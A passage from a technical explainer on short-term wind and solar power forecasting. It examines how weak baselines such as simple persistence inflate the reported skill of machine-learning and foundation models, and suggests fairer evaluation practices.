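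The age of the weather forecasts affects that crossing point. Baggio and colleagues had only one AROME run a day, from midnight, and used it for forecasts issued as late as 18:00. For forecasts issued in the afternoon, a fresher run would have overtaken persistence sooner. For those issued just after midnight, the comparison has AROME overtaking persistence too soon, because an operator would not yet have had that run's results.

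AROME's errors also include local biases that a forecaster can correct. A neural network that used only AROME's output cut AROME's error by about 27%. With that reduction, the forecast would still have been about 9% worse than persistence at one hour, but would probably have become more accurate than persistence during the second hour.

In Switzerland, neural networks trained on station readings beat both kinds of persistence at every horizon. They also beat ICON, the national weather service's detailed physical model, up to about 12 hours ahead. Averaged over 24 hours, ICON's velocity error was 25% lower than that of simple persistence, and the best network's was 35% lower. The networks probably did well mainly because they could use readings from neighbouring stations and learn each site's typical wind patterns.

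Machine-learned global weather models have not yet much changed the horizon at which weather models become more accurate than persistence. *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (2026) compares two of them, GraphCast and FCN3, with HRES, the European Centre's physical model. Over horizons from six to 72 hours, HRES had an RMSE of 2.89 metres per second, GraphCast 2.94 and FCN3 2.96. Replacing one with another would therefore make little difference at six hours, when persistence is usually already less accurate. The comparison does not cover the first few hours, when weather models overtake persistence.

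Recent turbine readings remain valuable for wind forecasting even once weather information becomes useful. *Fourier Geometric Wind Power Forecasting with Numerical Weather Prediction* (2026) combines turbine records with weather fields at three wind farms. Adding the weather fields reduced the error at all three, and by more at longer horizons. Forecasts from the weather fields alone were less accurate than those from the combination. The fields came from CERRA, a reconstruction of past European weather, so live weather forecasts would probably help somewhat less.

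Forecasters often switch methods later than the French results suggest. *Seamless short- to mid-term probabilistic wind power forecasting* (2025) describes methods based on past readings as characteristic of the first six hours and weather models as necessary after that, though it notes that the field has no well-defined threshold. In south-eastern France, using persistence for the first six hours before switching to AROME would have meant an RMSE 31% higher than AROME's by the sixth hour.

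## How the choice of baseline changes the reported skill of machine learning

Suppose a neural network forecasts noon irradiance from 09:00 data with an RMSE of 180 W/m², and an improved version has an RMSE of 170 W/m². The table gives the skill of both against simple forecasts from the worked example.

| Baseline | RMSE of baseline | Skill at RMSE 180 | Skill at RMSE 170 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple persistence | 347 | 48% | 51% |
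| Cyclic persistence | 237 | 24% | 28% |
| Smart persistence, ratio of averages | 212 | 15% | 20% |
| Average for the target hour | 200 | 10% | 15% |
| Best linear forecast | 173 | −4% | 2% |

A paper could accurately report that the network has a skill of 48% against simple persistence, but most of that skill comes from accounting for the sun being higher at noon than at 09:00. The noon average, which contains no information about today's weather, already has a skill of 42% against the same baseline. A regression line with one input is more skillful than the network.

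A weak baseline also makes progress harder to see. Cutting the RMSE from 180 to 170 adds only 3 points of skill against simple persistence, but it adds 6 points against the best linear forecast and takes the model from less accurate than that forecast to more accurate.

### Apparent skill from pooled data

Weather forecasters have run into the same problem when pooling places instead of hours. In *Measuring forecast skill*, Hamill and Juras (2006) imagined a planet with two islands, where the daily maximum temperature on each island varies at random around that island's own average. The forecasts for each island are random draws from that island's temperature distribution, so they have no skill on either island. Hamill and Juras scored forecasts of whether the temperature would exceed zero. When they pooled the islands, three common skill scores were all positive, and they rose as the islands'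 averages moved apart.

The Brier skill score compares the mean squared error of a probability forecast with that of a reference forecast. Suppose the average temperature is one standard deviation above zero on a warm island and one below zero on a cold island. The temperature then exceeds zero on 84% of days on the warm island and 16% on the cold one. Forecasting those percentages gives a mean squared error of 0.13. A reference that pools the two islands forecasts 50% for both and has an error of 0.25. The apparent skill is therefore 47%, and it comes entirely from the difference between the islands' averages.

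Hamill and Juras note that pooling different seasons or times of day can have the same effect. Simple persistence also ignores the time of day, though it isn't a pooled average, so the skill score of any model that uses the time of day includes the gain from doing so.

Pooling also gives more weight to cases with more variable outcomes. In a second experiment, the forecasts had no skill on one island and a score of 0.53 on the other, where temperatures varied three times as much. The pooled score was 0.50, although the two scores averaged about 0.27. In solar data, noon values vary more than early-morning values, so they get more weight. If a model's RMSE is 200 W/m² at noon and 50 W/m² at 07:00, halving the 07:00 error lowers the pooled RMSE for the two hours by only 2%.

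The effect is large in real forecasts too. Hamill and Juras scored forecasts of more than 5 mm of precipitation in a day across the contiguous United States, for January and February from 1979 to 2003. The score was 0.415 when they pooled every location, but about 0.28 when they grouped locations by how often such precipitation falls, scored each group separately and averaged the results.

They recommend that kind of grouping, and also scoring a climatological forecast first to check that its skill is zero. Simple persistence fails this check as a solar baseline, because the noon average has a skill of 42% against it.

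### What surveys of solar papers found

Dazhi Yang complained in AIP Publishing's *New Standard of Reference for Assessing Solar Forecast Proposed* (2019) that "all papers claim superiority, which is clearly not possible". Yang, Yang and colleagues (2021) add in *On predictability of solar irradiance* that fair comparisons are very rare and that readers should be sceptical of claims of superiority until researchers can justify them.

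The claims could all be true, since every new model can beat the baselines its authors chose on the data they chose. But that doesn't make each new model the best so far, and a reader can't rank two models that beat different baselines at different sites.

Nguyen and Müsgens (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of Solar Forecasting Based on Skill Score*, collected 4,687 skill scores from 188 papers and used regression to separate the effect of the baseline from those of climate, inputs, type of model and other features. Their reference baseline combined smart persistence and climatology. The table shows how many percentage points higher the skill score was with a weaker baseline. For comparison, the last column gives the largest gain from any type of model over ordinary time-series methods.

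| Horizon | Simple persistence as baseline | Smart persistence as baseline | Best type of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 hour | +16 | +11 | +13 |
| 1 to 6 hours | +52 | +27 | +21 |
| Over 6 hours | +11 | +9 | +8 |

So a researcher forecasting one to six hours ahead could raise reported skill more by choosing simple persistence as the baseline than by adopting the best type of model. The worked example gives almost the same gap, 52 points, between simple persistence and CLIPER on the index. The close match is partly luck, because the example covers one pair of hours and uses invented figures.

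The gap is probably small beyond six hours because "persistence" in many of those papers means cyclic persistence. The word has the same meaning in *What drives the accuracy of PV output forecasts?* (2021), an earlier study by the same two researchers.

These differences come from comparing papers, few of which scored one model against all three baselines. Researchers who choose a baseline that is harder to beat may also differ in ways the regression doesn't account for. The regression explains about half the variation in skill from one to six hours ahead, but only a fifth within the first hour.

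Nguyen and Müsgens found that individual machine-learning models scored about 3 points lower than time-series methods for forecasts up to an hour ahead, and about the same at longer horizons. Models that combined several methods scored best.

Skill also depends on the forecast horizon. It rose by about 20 points over the first hour and by 3.6 points for each further hour up to six, then declined slowly. The rise occurs because persistence becomes less accurate, so a paper can report higher skill at four hours than at one even though its errors are larger at four.

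Short test periods can also make models look more accurate than they are. The 2021 study reviewed 180 papers on solar power and found that reported errors grew with the length of the test period. It treats this as some evidence of "cherry picking" and recommends testing on at least a year of data. A short test can also give low errors without cherry picking, if it happens to fall in a season of settled weather.

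### Night hours and percentages

Including the night lowers the RMSE of a solar forecast but does not necessarily change its skill relative to persistence. When the model and persistence both correctly forecast zero at night, their RMSEs fall in the same proportion. A network that forecasts a few watts at midnight has slightly lower skill as a result, because persistence has no error then.

Forecasts issued before dawn for daylight hours have a much larger effect on reported skill. Suppose a model's RMSE is 100 W/m² for every daytime target. Smart persistence has an RMSE of 120 W/m² for forecasts issued in daylight, but 400 W/m² for those issued before dawn, when it has no sunlight to work from and forecasts zero. The model's skill is 17% if all the forecasts are issued in daylight, but 52% if a fifth are issued before dawn.

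The choice of divisor matters only when a paper reports percentage errors without a skill score, as some recent tests of pretrained models do.

### Deep networks for solar power

Several recent tests of deep networks use smart persistence, so the sun's movement inflates their results much less.

*IMPACT* (Katiyar, Feng and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the output of a 205 MW solar plant 10 to 110 minutes ahead, using data from January 2020 to October 2023. The network of the same name combines the plant's recent output with readings from 112 inverters, weather measurements and the sun's position. The paper compares it with smart persistence and 13 other models. Averaged over all horizons, the network's RMSE was 16% lower than smart persistence's.

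But their main score was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a range of forecast outcomes with what happened and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single value. IMPACT's skill on that score was 30%. The baseline was smart persistence with an uncertainty range around it, and using past errors to correct that range improved the baseline by 11% without changing its central forecast. Against the corrected baseline, IMPACT's skill is about 22%.

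Averaging over horizons hid a failure by every other model. At ten minutes, all 13 had a worse CRPS than smart persistence:

| Model | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 110 minutes | Average, 11 horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMPACT | 17% | 26% | 33% | 30% |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | −24% | 16% | 31% | 20% |
| LSTM (recurrent network) | −52% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| PatchTST (transformer) | −105% | −18% | 0% | −14% |

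A reader who saw only the last column might use XGBoost for the ten-minute forecasts that control a battery, although smart persistence would do better at that horizon. IMPACT avoids this problem by starting from the smart persistence forecast and learning a correction to it, so it doesn't have to learn from scratch that the next ten minutes will resemble the present.

IMPACT's skill was 47% in the morning, 24% at midday and 27% in the evening. Part of the morning advantage may come from the baseline, because smart persistence magnifies anomalies while the sun is climbing. Adding CLIPER would have shown how large that part is.

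In *SolarBench*, Nie, Campbell and colleagues (2026) tested networks that use sky-camera or satellite images at 11 sites in seven countries. They excluded night and measured skill against smart persistence at horizons from 10 minutes to two hours. The networks' median skill was about 10–20%, and they generally differed by only 3 to 6 points.

CLIPER could achieve a similar score without using images. For a stationary index with autocorrelation ρ, its RMSE is √[(1 + ρ)/2] times that of persistence, which gives a skill of 10% when ρ is 0.62 and 20% when ρ is 0.28. The correlation at ten minutes is probably higher than either value, so the networks' gain there is more likely to come from the images. At two hours, some of the gain could come from forecasting closer to the average.

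Nie and colleagues also tested a small network that used only the past 15 minutes of measurements. It did much worse as the horizon lengthened, which they attribute to its lack of images. But the network wasn't given the time of day or a clear-sky value either, whereas smart persistence accounts for the sun's movement. Sky images also show where the sun is, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of cloud information from that of information about the time.

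The best image network typically needed about six months of local readings to match smart persistence and a year to beat it reliably. It needed more at sites with steadier skies, where persistence is harder to beat. Training the network on other sites first and then adapting it to the new site more than halved the local data it needed.

*Single-stage joint diffusion of sky images and clear-sky index* (2026) reports a CRPS of 36.9 W/m² for a network that generates possible future skies, compared with 56.1 W/m² for smart persistence, a skill of 34%. If the baseline forecast was a single value, as smart persistence usually is, part of that skill came from expressing uncertainty at all. Katiyar and colleagues' corrected baseline shows that a simple forecast can achieve some of the same improvement.

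For forecasts a day ahead, a weather model is a harder baseline to beat than persistence. *SolarSeer* (2025) describes a network that turns past satellite images into 24-hour irradiance forecasts for the contiguous United States. The network's RMSE was 27% lower than that of HRRR, the US government's detailed short-range weather model, when scored against a gridded reconstruction of the weather, and 15% lower at 1,800 ground stations. Some of the advantage may come from the first few hours, when satellite forecasts usually beat weather models.

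### Pretrained models

Time-series foundation models are large networks that learn from many unrelated series and can forecast a new one without further training, which forecasters call zero-shot use. An obvious use is forecasting for a new solar plant that has no records. Khan and colleagues warn that most of these models make little or no use of weather forecasts, the main source of day-ahead skill, and consider their value for operating solar plants unsettled.

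*Time series Foundation Models based on Physics-Informed Synthetic Histories* (Longarini, Rongoni and colleagues, 2026) tested five time series foundation models on 440 rooftop solar systems in Australia, Britain and the United States. The models forecast each day's total output up to 15 days ahead, starting from a simulated history and receiving the real output as it accumulated. The baselines were simple persistence and cyclic persistence, both unadjusted. The table gives the mean absolute error in kilowatt-hours per kilowatt of capacity per day.

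| Forecast | Receives the actual future weather | Error | Skill against simple persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-TS | Yes | 0.51 | 64% |
| Chronos-2 | Yes | 0.54 | 62% |
| TimesFM 2.5 | Yes | 0.60 | 58% |
| Prophet (a classical method) | Yes | 1.01 | 29% |
| TiRex | No | 1.06 | 26% |
| Moirai 2.0 | No | 1.11 | 22% |
| Simple persistence | No | 1.43 | 0% |
| Cyclic persistence | No | 1.63 | −14% |

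The three best models were given the actual future weather, which Longarini and colleagues acknowledge makes the results optimistic. The two foundation models that weren't, TiRex and Moirai, improved on persistence by 22–26%. The models forecast daily totals, so the sun's movement during the day can't explain this improvement. But once one day's weather no longer predicts another's, a good seasonal average has an RMSE 29% below that of persistence. The study didn't include such an average, so TiRex and Moirai may have learned little more than to forecast near the mean.

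Za'ter and Hodge (2026), in *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications*, compared foundation models with other networks on simulated output from solar and wind sites in Texas. Without training on the Texas data, the best model, TimesFM, had a day-ahead mean absolute error of 9.3% of peak output for solar and 8.7% for wind. Za'ter and Hodge judge that too high for practical use. After training, its errors were:

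| | Solar, 1 hour | Solar, 24 hours | Wind, 1 hour | Wind, 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 2.1% | 3.7% | 1.8% | 3.8% |
| LSTM | 3.1% | 6.7% | 2.8% | 6.9% |

For these two models, the foundation models' advantage widens by the 24-hour horizon, from 32% to 45% for solar and from 36% to 44% for wind, although the paper states that it narrows.

None of their comparisons includes persistence, which makes the wind results hard to judge. TimesFM's RMSE one hour ahead was 2.9% of peak output. Persistence would have an RMSE of about 10%, assuming the correlations measured at the Danish wind farm and a standard deviation of 30% of capacity. A 70% improvement over persistence would be surprising, since the French network that combined station readings with two weather models beat it by only 6% at one hour. The simulated wind may simply be smoother than real wind, in which case persistence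 would also have done very well.

Za'ter and Hodge trained ten models on each of five amounts of data. In all 50 cases, the day-ahead wind error was between 0.12 and 0.23 percentage points higher than the solar error, even though the errors ranged from under 4% to over 27%. This is hard to explain, because the errors for two such different resources would not normally move together so closely. A persistence score for each resource would give readers an independent check.

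Developers of wind-specific foundation models also compare them mainly with other learned models. In *WindFM*, Fan, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on simulated data from more than 126,000 US sites. At sites not in its training data, its mean absolute error was 11% below the lowest among eight rival models, but its RMSE was only 0.5% below the lowest. With 15-minute data, its error also fell from 0.99 for forecasts over 12 hours to 0.88 over 36, and the rivals' errors mostly fell too. Forecasting further ahead doesn't get easier, so the longer tests presumably covered easier periods. A persistence score for each test would show how much they differed in difficulty.

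*Tyan-WP* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used the same simulated archive for a model that forecasts up to four hours ahead, and reports an RMSE 16.6% lower than that of general-purpose foundation models. Persistence is still a strong baseline for wind at those horizons, so outperforming other networks doesn't establish that the model outperforms persistence.

General forecasting benchmarks commonly use a different default baseline, the seasonal naive forecast, which is cyclic persistence. They divide each model's error by that of this forecast so that they can average over series with different units. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports that three zero-shot foundation models had lower normalised errors on GIFT-Eval, a collection of many kinds of series, than every statistical or neural baseline it lists.

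Cyclic persistence is a reasonable baseline for forecasting solar output several hours ahead but a weak one at short horizons. In the worked example, if successive days had a correlation of 0.3, cyclic persistence would have an RMSE of 154 W/m² for 09:30, compared with 83 W/m² for simple persistence. Simple persistence, which only repeats the last reading, would therefore have a skill of 46% against cyclic persistence. For wind one hour ahead, that skill would be 72%, based on the Danish correlations.

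The next table sets the tests side by side.

| Test | Data | Horizon | Baseline | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katiyar and colleagues | One US solar plant | 10–110 minutes | Smart persistence | RMSE 16% |
| Nie and colleagues | 11 solar sites | 10–120 minutes | Smart persistence | RMSE 10–20% (median) |
| *Single-stage joint diffusion* | Sky images | Very short term | Smart persistence | CRPS 34% |
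| *SolarSeer* | 1,800 US stations | 24 hours | Weather model | RMSE 15% |
| Longarini and colleagues | 440 rooftop systems | Up to 15 days | Simple and cyclic persistence | Absolute error 22–64% against simple |
| Za'ter and Hodge | Simulated Texas solar and wind | 1, 6 and 24 hours | Other networks | Absolute error 32–45%, TimesFM against LSTM |
| Fan and colleagues | Simulated US wind | 12 hours and longer | Other learned models | RMSE 0.5% |
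| Huang and colleagues | Simulated US wind | Up to 4 hours | Other learned models | RMSE 17% |

### Networks that copy the last reading

A network trained to minimise squared error learns to forecast the average outcome that follows its inputs. At short horizons that average is close to the latest reading, so a well-trained network's forecast will nearly match that reading.

For wind half an hour ahead, where the Danish correlation is 0.968, the best forecast from one reading puts a weight of 0.968 on that reading and 0.032 on the mean. Its RMSE is less than 1% below that of persistence. Any larger improvement has to come from other information, such as older readings, neighbouring sites or a weather forecast.

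A forecast that only copies the latest measurement can look impressive on a graph covering several days, because it follows every rise and fall and its half-hour delay is too small to see. Persistence would explain 94% of the variance in this example, so a network with a reported R² of 0.94 may have learned only to copy.

The most direct way to detect copying is to score persistence on exactly the same cases as the model. *A Controlled Visual-Backbone Benchmark for Multimodal Short-Term Solar Irradiance Forecasting* (2026) computes smart persistence on the samples that remain after filtering for each model. It also replaces the image features with zeros while keeping everything else the same. If the error hardly changes, the model was getting little information from the images.

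Another common test is to shift the forecast in time. If the forecast matches the reading at the time of issue better than the reading at the target time, the network is mostly copying the earlier reading. That doesn't prove the network is bad, because the best possible forecast from a single reading also matches the earlier reading better.

A more informative test subtracts the latest reading from both the forecast and the outcome, then correlates the two differences. Pure persistence forecasts no change. In the Danish example, the best one-reading forecast has a correlation of only 0.13 with the actual change, so a much higher value would show that the network predicts changes in the wind better than the latest reading alone can.

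The same training explains why image-based networks tend to miss sudden ramps. If irradiance in half an hour is equally likely to be 300 or 900 W/m², whichever it is now, a network will forecast 600 and have an RMSE of 300. Persistence will be exactly right half the time and off by 600 the other half, for an RMSE of 424. The network's skill is therefore 29%, even though it never forecasts either value that can occur.

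Nie and colleagues counted how many sudden ramps each model forecast in the right direction and to within 30% of the right size. The image networks often caught fewer than 5%. Smart persistence usually caught more, but mainly because it carries recent fluctuations forward, so its success with ramps doesn't show that it can predict them.

### The case for a fixed baseline

Simple persistence has no settings, so every researcher applies it the same way, whereas fitted baselines require choices about how long a record to use, how to group hours and months, and how to treat sunrise. Smart persistence also depends on its clear-sky model. In the Corsican tests, the best model at Ajaccio has a one-hour skill of 7% against smart persistence with a realistic haze setting and 23% with an unrealistic one, and a paper could report either figure as skill against "smart persistence".

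The best baseline also depends on which quality of a forecast is being judged. Yang found that climatology combined with persistence was the best reference for judging reliability, but that a form of persistence was better for judging how well a forecast distinguishes between different situations. Yang suggests this may be why the field has not agreed on one baseline.

But a fixed formula doesn't make skill comparable between sites. In the worked example, the best linear forecast for 09:30 has a skill of 31% against simple persistence. If both standard deviations were only 40 W/m², as in a desert, and the rise in the mean and the correlation stayed the same, the same method would have a skill of 72%. The increase would occur only because the sun's movement accounts for more of the baseline's error.

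A baseline can be fitted without tuning. *Probabilistic solar forecasting* (Gneiting, Lerch and Schulz, 2023) proposes one that uses past pairs of clear-sky and measured irradiance to estimate the distribution of measured irradiance at each clear-sky value. It assumes only that a higher clear-sky value shifts the whole distribution upwards. Two researchers with the same records and clear-sky values will therefore get the same baseline, but they still have to agree on the clear-sky model and the years of data.

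Researchers can avoid choosing between the two arguments by reporting several baselines. Simple persistence allows comparison with older papers. The average for the target hour shows how much skill comes from knowing the time of day. CLIPER on the clear-sky index shows how much skill remains after a simple use of the latest reading. Nguyen and Müsgens also recommend a similar baseline. For wind, researchers can report persistence and a weighted average of persistence and the mean, adding a weather model for forecasts more than a few hours ahead.

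Studies should report scores separately for each horizon and, for solar, each hour of the day, since an average can hide that a model is worse than the baseline at ten minutes or better only in the morning. Splitting the data this way leaves fewer cases for each score. Because weather persists for days, a year's 365 noons are equivalent to only about 100 independent cases, so the RMSE for a single hour is uncertain by roughly 7%. Scoring both forecasts on the same days makes their ratio more precise, but a skill of 2% or 3% at one hour could still easily be chance. Grouping neighbouring hours or testing for several years would make such small differences easier to trust.
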